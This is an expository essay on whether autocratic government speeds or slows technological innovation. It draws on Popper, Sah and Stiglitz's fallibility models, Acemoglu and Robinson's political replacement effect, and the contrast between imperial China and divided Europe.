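# Autocracy and Technological Innovation: The Evidence from China, Europe and Russia

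## What the question asks and how innovation is measured

Economists, political scientists and historians have long disagreed about how autocratic government affects technological innovation. An autocracy is, roughly, a state where voters cannot remove their rulers. Some scholars argue that such rulers hinder innovation because they silence people who would point out errors. Others argue that they help it because they can commit a country's money and talent to a hard task without first persuading a parliament.

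The philosopher Karl Popper gave the first view its classic form. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, from the 1940s, he attacked the belief of Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill that science and industry advance because the human mind naturally tends that way. Popper replied that minds also tend towards forgetfulness, indolence and dogmatism, so progress must depend on outside conditions. To find them, he imagined how someone might halt progress by closing or controlling laboratories, journals, conferences, universities and printing presses. All of these are institutions that a government can take over. He concluded, in a passage reprinted in *Situational logic in The Poverty of Historicism* (2010), that scientific advances are "the results not of isolated efforts but of the free competition of thought". Competing hypotheses need advocates, a jury and a public, he argued, and these need money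 and legal protection. Progress therefore rests largely "on political institutions that safeguard the freedom of thought: on democracy". As *Popper’s Institutional Turn* (2017) recounts, he thought objectivity came from scientists' public criticism of one another rather than from unusual fair-mindedness, and that whatever impartiality an individual has is a result of that criticism.

Thomas Friedman's *New York Times* column *Our One-Party Democracy* (2009) is a well-known statement of the second view. Exasperated by the US Congress and its debates on health care and climate, Friedman granted that one-party autocracy has drawbacks but saw "great advantages" in it where the leaders are "reasonably enlightened", as he thought China's were. Such a party, he wrote, "can just impose the politically difficult but critically important policies" that a society needs. In the next sentence, which the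 free-market blog Cafe Hayek reprinted in dismay in *Thomas Friedman–scary* (2009), he wrote that China meant to overtake the United States in electric cars, solar power, batteries, nuclear power and wind power. Lee Kuan Yew, the founding leader of Singapore, had made the same case in general terms, arguing that authoritarian states can plan for the long term and pass unpopular reforms. The political scientist Maya Tudor notes that policymakers in China, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam still cite the idea.

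These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Popper was writing about how people discover what is true and Friedman about how a government carries out what it already believes. Both could be right if discovery needs critics but carrying out a plan needs command. However, Friedman's argument works only if the "reasonably enlightened" party has chosen the right policies, and on Popper's account nobody can tell whether it has unless critics are free to speak.

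### Autocracy and democracy as matters of degree

In an autocracy, voters cannot remove the rulers through competitive elections, and few independent bodies can check them. A democracy has competitive elections and legally protects speech, association and opposition. Most countries now hold elections of some kind, so elections alone do not show that a country is a democracy. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, therefore split each category in two. A closed autocracy has no real electoral contest for the chief executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections but distorts them so much that voters cannot hold the rulers to account. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections and the freedoms that make them meaningful. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive.

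Lührmann and colleagues classify a country as a democracy only if it scores above 0.5 on their index of electoral democracy and passes separate tests for multiparty and fair elections. The index is built from 41 indicators and runs from 0 to 1. Any such cut-off is arbitrary, and scholars have put it in many places. One survey found at least 18 ways of using a single popular dataset, Polity, to decide which countries are democracies.

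How researchers classify countries as democracies or autocracies can change the results. One group of political scientists counts a country as democratic only after power has changed hands under the existing electoral rules. Governments that preside over growth tend to win re-election, so this rule classifies some thriving democracies as autocracies. Later work showed that the rule leads researchers to underestimate the effect of democracy on growth.

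*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one countries are so close to the line between the two that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The report classes China as a closed autocracy, with one of the lowest scores in the world, and Russia as an electoral autocracy. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years.

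In earlier centuries almost no state would have passed these tests. In 1800 Britain had a parliament that could refuse the king money, while the emperor of China faced no such body. But only a small minority of British men could vote. Comparisons of states in this period therefore mostly concern how many checks a ruler faced, rather than whether a state was a democracy in the modern sense.

### Who rules, who decides and who may trade

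Friedman's picture of a party that can "just impose" policies conflates regime, centralisation and economic freedom, which vary separately. The regime is who holds political power and how they can lose it. Centralisation is the extent to which a few people make the decisions. Economic freedom is how far people may own property, start firms, set prices and trade without asking permission.

Democracies can centralise research. The elected government of the United States put a single army general in charge of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret between 1942 and 1945, at sites that most members of Congress knew nothing about. The project became the model for the large state research programmes of the post-war decades, known as Big Science. Popper disliked these too, and according to *Popper's Institutional Turn*, he complained in unpublished lectures of too much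 money chasing too few ideas. Britain had already debated whether the government should direct research, a choice it could make either way without giving up elections. In 1939 the Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal called for the government to control the national research effort, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi led the defence of scientists' autonomy.

An autocracy can leave markets alone. The military government that seized power in Chile in 1973 under General Augusto Pinochet closed Congress and banned political parties. It also freed most prices, sold state companies and by 1979 had cut tariffs to a nearly uniform 10 per cent, well below what many democracies charged at the time.

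So when an autocracy does well, the cause may be its markets or a single well-run programme, either of which a democracy could also have had. Similarly, a democracy's good results may come more from secure property and open trade than from free speech. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, treat these as distinct routes, one through pro-market institutions and the other, which is Popper's, through the way a society processes information.

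### Invention, innovation and diffusion

An invention is a new device or method that someone has shown to be possible, perhaps only on paper or in a laboratory. It becomes an innovation when somebody brings it into use as a product or process. Diffusion is its spread through the economy from then on. Long gaps can separate the stages. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930. Jet fighters entered service in 1944 and the first jet airliner in 1952, and airlines needed roughly another decade to replace propeller aircraft on most of their long routes. A country can be strong at one stage and weak at the next, since it may have good laboratories but lack firms willing to risk money on their inventions, or customers free to buy the resulting products.

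A second distinction is between countries at the technological frontier and countries behind it. The frontier is the best technology in use anywhere in the world at a given time. Countries behind it can grow by catch-up, which means adopting and adapting what others already have. Catch-up can be very fast and last a very long time. If a country's output per worker is a tenth of the leader's and grows at 7 per cent a year, it takes 34 years to reach the leader's starting level, and in principle the country can get there without inventing anything.

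Catching up and innovating at the frontier call for different abilities. A government directing catch-up can visit a working steel mill or power station to see what it needs to build. It then has to find the capital, import the machines, train the engineers and connect the mill to the railway. The power to command may be useful for this work. At the frontier, nobody knows which design will succeed and most attempts fail, so a country needs many people to try different things and needs to stop the failures early. A record of rapid catch-up is therefore weak evidence that the same government will do well at the frontier. Likewise, a country that makes brilliant discoveries may still be slow to equip its ordinary farms and factories.

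### Five imperfect measures

Nobody can observe innovation directly, so researchers count its traces.

Researchers most often measure innovation by counting patents, which are temporary legal monopolies that a state grants to inventors in return for publishing their inventions. *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues, for instance, uses patent and trademark applications to compare 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. Patents are plentiful, dated and sorted by technology. But a simple count gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a jet engine, and governments can inflate the count by paying people to file, as China's did.

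Researchers identify important patents by counting forward citations, which are citations from later patents. An invention that many others build on should receive more of them. Because citations take years to accumulate, the measure is least informative about recent patents, which is a problem when studying a country that has changed quickly.

Counts of scientific papers measure an earlier stage, the research that leads to some inventions. However, they record knowledge and not its use, and they partly reflect the pressure on scientists to publish for the sake of their careers. Some published research is also unsound. Richard Horton, as editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, wrote that "much of the scientific literature, perhaps half," may be untrue.

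Total factor productivity takes the opposite approach and looks for the effect of technology on the whole economy. It is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain, and economists usually calculate its growth by subtraction:

growth of productivity = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

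Suppose output grows by 6 per cent a year, capital by 9 and labour by 1, and that 40 per cent of income goes to capital and the rest to labour. Capital then accounts for 3.6 points of growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.8 points for productivity. Because productivity growth is calculated as a remainder, any error in the other figures carries over into it. If the statistical office has overstated output growth by one point, the true remainder is 0.8, and more than half of the apparent technical progress disappears. The remainder also includes gains that involve no new technology, such as when a farm labourer moves to a better-organised job in a factory.

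Market share, the last of the five measures, shows whether people buy the product. It comes closest to measuring innovation in the sense of bringing something into use, and it suits Friedman's examples of cars and solar panels well. But a firm can also win customers because its government covers its losses or keeps its rivals out, and sales figures alone are not enough to tell whether this happened.

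Two authors may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same country in the same year without either making a mistake, because one relies on cited patents and the other on market share.

### What would count as evidence

Democracies innovate more than autocracies on average. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, start from that fact and ask whether becoming a democracy makes a country more innovative. The average cannot answer this because, as Tudor puts it, democracies are not randomly distributed around the world. They also tend to be richer and better schooled, and wealth and schooling may lead to both democracy and innovation.

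Picking out a famous success is also misleading. Tudor reports that in every decade since the 1960s, autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies. Looking only at the fastest-growing ones therefore overstates how well autocracies perform.

Comparing a country with its own past can also mislead, because countries tend to become democracies just after an economic slump, as Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. Some of the growth that follows may be ordinary recovery that would have happened under the old regime too.

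To judge how autocracy affects innovation, researchers would need to compare what a country did with what it would have done in the same years under another regime. Nobody can observe that alternative, so they look for substitutes.

A natural experiment is a historical event that changed institutions in some places and left similar places alone, much as a scientist treats one group of patients and not another. An invading army might impose new laws on a few provinces and turn back before it reached their neighbours. If the provinces were alike beforehand, the neighbours show roughly what would have happened without the new laws. The comparison is weak because the provinces may already have differed, and because armies bring other things besides laws.

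When no such clean break exists, researchers can use an instrumental variable, an outside influence that pushes countries towards one regime or another but has no separate effect on the outcome under study. Acemoglu and colleagues used regional waves of democratisation. Countries often turn democratic when others in their region with a similar political history do so, and this outside push depends little on a country's own economic prospects. The researchers isolated the part of each country's political change that the wave predicted and tested whether income rose afterwards. They estimate that democratisation raises income per person by about 25 per cent over 25 years, compared with what it would otherwise have been. The method fails if the wave is linked to income in some other way, for example if a regional recession both topples governments and damages trade, and they took care to separate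 the two. However, they measured income, which can rise without innovation.

They also warn against choosing too flattering an alternative. A North Korea that became democratic by their measure would come to resemble the average electoral democracy in their data, not South Korea. In 2010, the electoral democracies in their data included Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal.

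## Why central decisions can speed up innovation or multiply errors

Governments and firms sometimes back bad ideas and turn down good ones. How often this happens depends partly on the ability of the people who decide and partly on how many of them have to agree. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz used a model with only two decision makers to work out how the number of required approvals affects these mistakes.

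### One approval or two

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz imagine two equally able people who judge a stream of good and bad projects without knowing for certain which are which. Each person judges a good project to be good with probability p1 and a bad one to be good with probability p2. They have some skill, so p1 is larger than p2. They tell each other only yes or no.

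In a polyarchy, either person can start a project alone, and a project that one of them rejects goes to the other. In a hierarchy, both must approve. If each person approves a given project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)p and a hierarchy accepts it with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and also more bad ones.

The two arrangements have different results only when the two people disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The polyarchy then goes ahead and the hierarchy does not. So a hierarchy does better if the disputed projects lose money on average. Let s be the share of projects that are good, G the gain from a good one and L the loss from a bad one. The hierarchy wins when

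s × G × p1(1 − p1) < (1 − s) × L × p2(1 − p2)

Suppose that p1 is 0.7 and p2 is 0.3, that one project in ten is good, and that each bad one loses 1. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are good and 900 are bad. The reviewers disagree about 42 per cent of each kind, or 42 good projects and 378 bad ones. Trying all the disputed projects breaks even when each good one returns 9. If a good project returns 20, the disputed projects earn 840 and lose 378, so it pays to try them all. If a good project returns only 5, they earn 210 and still lose 378, so requiring both reviewers to approve saves money.

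| Return on a good project | Polyarchy, per proposal | Hierarchy, per proposal | Three competing pairs, per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 1.36 | 0.90 | 1.51 |

The last column shows a mixture, in which three pairs of reviewers work separately and a project goes ahead if both members of any one pair approve it. It accepts 87 per cent of good projects and 25 per cent of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz compare it, "rather loosely", to a market economy, where each firm is a hierarchy but an inventor rejected by one firm can try another. The mixture needs up to six reviewers instead of two, and the table doesn't include their cost.

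The example favours polyarchy where successes are rare and very large, because one missed success then outweighs the losses from many failures. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, describes innovation this way. Routine projects almost never bring extraordinary returns, while a few innovative ones do and many of the rest lose the whole investment. Innovative projects are also unfamiliar, so even experts have little experience to judge them by and may reject very good proposals. When photocopying became feasible, almost every large office-equipment company failed to see a market for it, and Xerox was the exception. If a single company had controlled the industry, it would probably have rejected the technology too.

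Requiring a central authority's approval should do less harm when a country is catching up technologically, because people can inspect a working example before they decide. If p1 were 0.95 and p2 were 0.05, the reviewers would disagree about fewer than one project in ten. If reviewers never made mistakes, hierarchy and polyarchy would perform identically.

Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984) assumes that even the best project brings a limited profit, while the worst can lose far more. They still find that polyarchy does better if the average project roughly breaks even and reviewers are strict. They also let reviewers adjust their standards. A reviewer in a polyarchy becomes stricter, knowing that nobody will check an approval and that some proposals have already been rejected by others. In a version with equal gains and losses, this added strictness is enough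 to make polyarchy do better whenever fewer than half of all projects are good. With the fixed probabilities of the example above, hierarchy would easily do better in that case. The result therefore depends a good deal on whether reviewers adjust their standards.

Central decision-making also affects what people propose. Scientists and inventors want their ideas to be used, so they will stop working on unfamiliar projects if the government almost always rejects them. The government may then find few bold proposals in its files and conclude that it has turned down very little.

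Sah and Stiglitz's argument concerns hierarchies in general, and they caution that they have not examined "the alleged correlation between hierarchies and authoritarianism". Democracies have hierarchies too, as the Manhattan Project showed. The head of a hierarchy can choose to delegate, but Sah and Stiglitz argue that this makes it equivalent to a polyarchy only if the head firmly commits not to interfere. Otherwise, somebody with the right to intervene is also obliged to do so when things go wrong, and must keep gathering information for that purpose. Such a commitment is harder for a ruler whom no court can hold to a promise, though such rulers have sometimes delegated widely, as China's did with regional experiments.

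### The same average with wider swings

Sah later applied the idea of fallible decision makers to whole societies. He compares a country to a fortune divided among investment managers, some better than others, though nobody can fully tell which in advance. If the owner picks managers at random from the same pool, the expected return is the same with one manager as with many, but the risk is much higher with one.

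Suppose each decision maker controls an equal share of the economy and achieves average growth of 3 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With one decision maker, the standard deviation of national growth is also 10 points. With twenty-five who act independently, good and bad results partly cancel out, and the standard deviation falls to 10 divided by the square root of 25, or 2 points. But if twenty-five ministers all follow the leader's line, they make the same mistakes and the standard deviation is 10 points again. A country can therefore have many offices and still be centralised in Sah's sense.

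Volatility typically lowers long-run output because growth compounds. An economy that alternates between growing by 13 per cent one year and shrinking by 7 per cent the next averages 3 per cent growth, but its output after fifty years is only 3.5 times its starting level. An economy that alternates between 5 and 1 per cent growth has the same average but reaches 4.3 times its starting level. Average output across many volatile countries need not be lower, since a few with long runs of luck raise it, but the typical volatile country ends up poorer.

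If three rulers in a row each raise output by half, it grows to 3.4 times its original size, but a fourth who destroys 70 per cent of it puts the country back where it began. Sah adds that there may be a threshold below which a country cannot easily recover, because lenders withdraw, the government shelves projects, and industry and finance suffer lasting damage. One bad dictator can push a country below that threshold within a few periods, and the advantages of central control may not make up for the damage.

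Letting one person choose successors also makes results vary more. In *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (1991), Sah and Stiglitz compare two managers who each choose their own successor with a boss who chooses both. Suppose a good manager picks a good successor 80 per cent of the time and a bad manager does so 40 per cent of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of managers are good under either system. But the boss's organisation has two bad managers 15 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent when managers choose separately, and two good ones 48 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent. This extra variation lowers average output if one good manager can do most of what is needed, but raises it if good managers are much more productive together, as they might be in a programme where every part has to work.

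According to Sah, people who credit centralised government with the success of South Korea and Singapore forget the many other developing countries that had it. Most developing countries were dictatorships in the four decades before he wrote, and with a handful of exceptions they did poorly. Tudor's finding about the fastest and slowest growers fits his argument. However, Sah assumes that centralised and decentralised societies have the same average performance, only to isolate the effect on risk, so his model cannot be used to judge which has the better average.

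### What one authority can do better

In the basic model of Sah and Stiglitz, each project succeeds or fails by itself. But many real investments depend on one another, and the case for central authority is strongest there. Suppose a coal mine, a railway and a steel mill each cost 10. Together they return 45, shared equally, but if any one is missing, the others earn nothing. If three separate investors each see a 70 per cent chance that each of the others will build, the chance that both do is 49 per cent, so each investor expects to get back 7.35 for an outlay of 10. All three stay out, and the country misses a profit of 15 that a government could secure by ordering all three projects to go ahead. Sah and Stiglitz accept that the case for hierarchy may be stronger where one organisation's decision affects the productivity of others' projects.

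Central decisions can also bring benefits of scale, because one authority can set a single standard, train engineers for several industries at once and avoid building the same laboratory twice. Lenin hoped to turn all of society into "a single office and a single factory". Soviet planners expected sharing tractors through central stations to more than make up for farmers' weaker incentives.

How long rulers expect to stay in power also matters. Sah notes that a new drug can take fifteen years or more to develop, and that many of those who approved it have retired by the time anybody knows whether it works. An elected government usually faces voters within four or five years, and a successor may cancel the programme. A ruler who expects to be in office for decades can wait for results, and so can a ruling party that expects to outlast its leaders.

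A strong ruler can also override people who would lose from a change. New technology often makes somebody's land, skill or licence less valuable, and a small group with a lot to lose may fight harder than a large public whose members would each gain a little. In Japan, the government that took over in 1868 quickly removed the regional lords' powers and began to industrialise rapidly. Elected governments can also defeat such groups, but they have to win votes and sometimes lawsuits first.

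Together, these points are a serious argument for central decisions. A ruler who has chosen a sound project with many connected parts may finish it years sooner than a parliament would. Friedman's "reasonably enlightened" party would be useful for this kind of work.

Central coordination can also slow innovation. It requires communication, and if each part of a plan has to wait for decisions about the others, the plan can't keep up with events. The delay does little harm when building a railway to a known design, but much more in an industry where the best design changes every year. Specialist departments can also block good projects if each has a veto. An unfamiliar project may have to satisfy the engineers, then the finance ministry and then the party. If a good project has to pass five levels, with a 70 per cent chance at each, it gets through only 17 per cent of the time.

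Reports also lose accuracy as they move up the hierarchy. Sah points out that this happens even among honest people, who simplify what they hear and adjust their opinions to those of the group. If each of four officials passes on a warning accurately 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the ruler intact 41 per cent of the time. Fear lowers the odds further, because an official whose career depends on a superior has good reason to leave out failed tests or missed targets. In a country without a free press, the ruler may have no other way to hear of them.

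The most serious problem is that a sole authority can continue with a mistake for as long as it has money. In a market, a firm that keeps choosing badly eventually goes bankrupt, and voters can remove a government that does the same. Mistaken rejections are even harder to notice, because a project that was never tried produces no results. If Xerox had turned down photocopying too, its managers would have had no sales figures from which to learn what they had missed.

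Choosing rulers and officials carefully helps only up to a point. Imperial China examined candidates for office for many centuries, and Britain later recruited small, highly selected services to run its colonies. Sah grants that careful selection is better than bribery and nepotism. But candidates pay for coaching to pass, and an examination tends to reward the abilities that were useful when it was designed. Nobody knows which abilities a society will need in thirty years, and a larger and more varied group of decision makers is more likely to include people who have them.

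### The ruler's dilemma

A ruler may also deliberately keep out a technology that they know would enrich the country. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain this by the political replacement effect. Innovation increases the income a ruler can tax, but it can also make the ruler easier to overthrow.

Innovation can threaten an autocrat for several reasons. New industries enrich merchants and manufacturers, who may use the money to compete for power. A ruler who knows which regions are rebellious can station troops there, but after a large economic change unrest may break out somewhere unexpected. Rulers have also survived because their skills suit existing conditions, and those skills may not suit new ones. Much that helps innovators carries the same risk. For example, the schools, railways and open press that help engineers learn from each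 other also help opponents organise.

In the model, adopting a technology costs nothing and multiplies output by k. Citizens will replace a ruler if they expect to be better off after paying the cost of doing so, and this cost is partly random. The ruler's built-in advantage is m after adopting the technology and γm after blocking it, where γ is at least 1. A new ruler always adopts the technology, so blocking it gives citizens a reason to want a change, worth k − 1. The ruler blocks when

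k × (½ + m) < ½ + γm − (k − 1)

The term in brackets on the left is the ruler's chance of staying in power after adopting the technology, and the whole right-hand side is the chance after blocking it. Both chances must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent and γ is 3.

| Ruler's position | Chance of survival if adopting | Chance of survival if blocking | Ruler's choice |
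|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage (m = 0) | 50% | 40% | Adopt |
| Some advantage (m = 0.15) | 65% | 85% | Block |
| Secure (m = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | Adopt |

In this model, a ruler with strong competitors adopts the technology because refusing would mean losing power, and a ruler who cannot lose power adopts it for the revenue. Rulers in between, who have a position worth protecting and a real chance of losing it, block the technology. Autocracy itself is therefore not the obstacle, and an autocrat who becomes somewhat less secure may start to oppose innovation.

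Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a threatened ruler may reject a technology even when offered a share of the profits, because nobody can credibly promise to pay a ruler who has lost power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its scientific background to the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, explains that an autocrat's promise of reform is also often not believable, because the autocrat can break it later. An entrepreneur who expects the state to seize a successful factory may decide not to build one.

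Three extensions of the model are easier to compare with history. Rulers are more likely to block change when they collect large rents from land or other old sources of wealth, because they would lose more if they lost power. They are less likely to block it when the workforce is well educated, because industry is then more profitable, though fear of losing power may also keep them from building schools. A strong foreign enemy makes them more willing to modernise, because a backward country is more likely to be invaded.

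The Habsburg Empire is a clear example of a ruler blocking new technology. Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and officials feared that factories would create a revolutionary working class. Between 1800 and 1860, industrial output per person rose from 7 to 11 in Austria-Hungary and from 16 to 64 in Britain, on an index where Britain in 1900 is 100. The Habsburg government began to promote industry vigorously only after the revolution of 1848. In Japan, change came after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The British aristocracy felt protected by the House of Lords and did not resist industrialisation, even though it reduced the value of their land.

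The quotations from officials show that some rulers feared technology for political reasons. They give weaker support to the claim that the rulers who block it are those in the middle, neither secure nor facing strong competition. Acemoglu and Robinson have no separate measure of how secure a ruler was, and they call their reading of the cases "necessarily speculative". They place the United States among the highly competitive countries and Britain among the secure ones, so they explain the two countries' success in opposite ways. With that much freedom, one could fit the model to almost any country after the fact. A proper test would have to establish how secure a ruler was before looking at what the ruler did.

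### Different institutions near the frontier

The arguments so far suggest that central control may do less harm, and perhaps some good, in a country that is catching up. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti turned this idea into a theory of growth, building on the historian Alexander Gerschenkron's observation that backward countries can advance quickly by borrowing. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, give a short version:

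growth of productivity = (share of sectors innovating × gain from each innovation) + (share of sectors imitating × (1/a − 1))

Here a is the country's productivity as a fraction of the frontier. A sector that imitates reaches the frontier, so imitation brings a large gain when a is small and none when a is 1.

In two hypothetical countries, each innovation raises productivity by 20 per cent. In the open country, 10 per cent of sectors innovate each year and 1 per cent imitate. The directed country discourages new firms but pushes existing ones to copy foreign technology, so 5 per cent of its sectors innovate and 2 per cent imitate.

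| Productivity relative to the frontier | Growth in the open country | Growth in the directed country |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% a year | 9% a year |
| 50% | 3% a year | 3% a year |
| 80% | 2.25% a year | 1.5% a year |

Direction works better while both countries are poor. But if the frontier advances by 2 per cent a year, the directed country stops gaining on it at about two-thirds of the way, while the open one continues to close the gap. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) draw a general conclusion of this kind in *Technology and Economic Development*. In the long run, they argue, every country grows at the same rate as the frontier and its institutions determine how far behind it stays, so bad institutions keep a country permanently poorer.

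A government could in principle change its methods as its country approaches the technological frontier. In *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (2006), Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti call the early method an investment-based strategy and the later one an innovation-based strategy. They find that poor countries may switch too soon without government intervention, so subsidies and limits on competition can help at first. But these policies create firms that depend on them. In a 2002 version of the paper, those firms bribe politicians to continue the old policies, and the country may never reach the frontier. Large established companies can block the switch in the same way. This is one proposed explanation for the middle-income trap, in which countries grow quickly out of poverty and then stall.

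This applies to any government that businesses can influence, including an elected one. Aghion and colleagues connect it to democracy by assuming that in a less democratic country, a successful innovator has a smaller chance of being free to enter the market. If that chance halves, only a quarter as many new firms get in, because would-be innovators foresee the barrier and halve their efforts too. The model predicts the most damage near the frontier, where a country has little left to copy, and statistical tests have given this prediction some support. However, the model defines democracy as freedom to enter a market, so it is more a theory of open markets than of elections. Under that definition, an autocracy that welcomed new firms would count as more democratic than an elected government that protected monopolies.

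### Predictions for the historical cases

These theories lead to predictions that could turn out to be false:

1. Where inventors have several possible backers, some important innovations should come from ideas that the first backer refused. If single authorities recognise unfamiliar winners just as often, the argument for polyarchy loses much of its force.
2. The performance of a centralised country should change sharply when its ruler or its ruler's policy changes, and its mistakes should affect every region at once. Local freedom to experiment should reduce both effects.
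3. Central programmes should do best when the goal is clear, the parts depend on each other and engineers can soon tell whether something works. They should do worst when success depends on what millions of customers will want.
4. Rulers who fear losing power should resist technologies that spread information or make independent groups rich, even when these are cheap and useful. A military defeat or a foreign threat should weaken the resistance.
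5. Countries that restrict new firms should catch up quickly and then stall short of the frontier. An autocracy that kept such restrictions and still led the world across many industries would be strong evidence against the theory, while one that led after opening its markets would not.

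## Imperial China and divided Europe before 1800

For well over a thousand years, people in China used techniques that Europeans lacked. Wheelbarrows were common there in the third century, roughly nine hundred years before Europeans had them, and Chinese craftsmen were the first to make paper, porcelain and magnetic compasses. Yet the science of Galileo and Newton, the steam engine and the mechanised cotton mill all came from Europe. For most of this time China was one empire under one ruler, while Europe had hundreds of princes, republics and self-governing cities. Many scholars think this political difference helps explain why Europe overtook China.

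### Needham's two questions

Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist, became the best-known Western historian of Chinese science through his multivolume *Science and Civilisation in China*. In his 1960s essay *Science and Society in East and West*, he asked why modern science had developed only in Europe. By modern science he meant mathematical hypotheses about nature combined with "relentless experimentation". Writers who discuss this "Needham question" usually include industry in it as well as science. Needham came to think it equally important to ask why, from about the first century BC to the fifteenth century AD, China had been much better than Europe at gaining and applying knowledge of nature.

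Needham looked for an explanation in social and economic structures, and dismissed those based on climate or on some defect of Chinese thought. In China, officials who did not inherit their posts ran the country for the emperor. They collected taxes, organised canals and flood defences and, from the second century BC, controlled salt and iron production. Needham believed that this bureaucracy would explain why modern science did not arise there, whereas Europe's military aristocracies gave way to merchants and then to industrialists. But he did not think Chinese society had always been hostile to technology. He had found no important case, before Western machines arrived in bulk, where it refused an invention for fear of unemployment. The theory that autocracy always stifles invention can't be right, because it doesn't explain how China led in technology for some fifteen centuries.

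Nathan Sivin, another historian of Chinese science, compared asking why the scientific revolution did not happen in China to asking why your name is not on page 3 of today's newspaper. The revolution happened once, so a comparison of China with Europe has only one case on each side. The two also differed in religion, family structure, writing and geography, any of which might help explain the outcome. Evidence from many Chinese dynasties or many European cities is therefore more informative than a single comparison of China with Europe.

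### Patrons and refuges in Europe

Edward Gibbon and David Hume thought in the eighteenth century that rivalry among Europe's states had helped knowledge advance. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, developed the idea in detail in his book *A Culture of Growth* (2016).

Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, starts his argument with the demand for scholars. Kings and nobles wanted physicians, tutors and people who could improve their gunnery, and a famous astronomer added to a court's prestige. His example is Vincenzo Viviani, a Florentine mathematician who had studied under Galileo. In 1666 Louis XIV of France and the king of Poland both offered Viviani well-paid posts, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany made him court mathematician to keep him. Patrons judged scholars by their reputation among other scholars, and scholars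 earned that reputation by publishing new results and attacking old ones.

Censorship was also difficult in Europe because it had many rulers. After the Church banned Galileo's books, admirers smuggled them out of Italy, and Protestant cities published them, as Mokyr recounts in a column for VoxEU. The Jesuits wanted to suppress Copernican astronomy but could not do so north of the Alps. Suppose that each ruler has a 90 per cent chance of suppressing an unwelcome idea. In an empire with one ruler, the idea has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. With twenty rulers who decide independently, the chance that all of them suppress it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12 per cent, so it has an 88 per cent chance of surviving somewhere. If all twenty obey the same church, its chance of surviving falls back to 10 per cent.

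Inventors could also move to another country. According to the traditional account, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting machine in 1589 because it would put hand knitters out of work. Lee took it to France, where Henry IV supported him. After Lee's death, his brother brought most of the machines back to England, where an industry grew up around them. Sah and Stiglitz's theory predicts cases like this wherever an inventor has several possible backers.

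Political division alone was not enough to start an industrial revolution. India, the Middle East and Africa had many competing states for much of their history, and no industrial revolution began there. Mokyr argues that Europe differed because it combined political division with a common intellectual life. Scholars wrote in Latin, exchanged letters across borders and called their community the Republic of Letters. An author in a small state could hope for readers across the continent, which mattered because a book on astronomy takes as long to write for a hundred readers as for ten thousand. The manufacturer Matthew Boulton applied the same reasoning to James Watt's steam engine, which he thought was not worth making "for three counties only" but was well worth making for the whole world. Mokyr's explanation is less convincing for the Islamic world, where scholars shared Arabic and travelled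 between rival courts.

The last step in the argument, from science to industry, is the weakest. Mokyr acknowledges that few eighteenth-century inventions came purely from science. He argues that craftsmen's improvements would eventually have run out without a better understanding of nature, and that Britain led because it had so many mechanics able to build and maintain complicated machines. In a podcast interview, *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), he traces their skill to apprenticeship. English boys could choose their masters in a fairly free market, while guilds on the Continent regulated training closely. If he is right, Britain's lead in industry owed much to economic freedom at home, which rivalry between states does not explain.

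### The end of the Ming voyages

A Chinese explorer who lost the emperor's support had no comparable ruler to turn to. The standard example is the end of the Ming dynasty's ocean voyages. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions through the South China Sea and the Indian Ocean, the first with about 255 ships and 27,800 men. The Yongle emperor, who ordered the first six, died in 1424, and his successor cancelled the voyages on taking the throne. The next emperor sent one last expedition. According to a history textbook from Macmillan, officials complained of the cost and the modest returns, and after 1474 all the remaining ships with three or more masts were broken up for timber. Christopher Columbus, by contrast, failed to win the king of Portugal's support and then spent years persuading the Spanish court, while his brother looked for backers in England and France.

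Historians disagree about why the voyages ended. Many point to their enormous cost. Others emphasise the Mongol threat on the northern frontier, or the hostility of Confucian officials to court eunuchs such as Zheng He, whom the Yongle emperor trusted with important missions. Historians also dispute the size of the largest ships, since the recorded length of well over 100 metres may be too great for a wooden hull.

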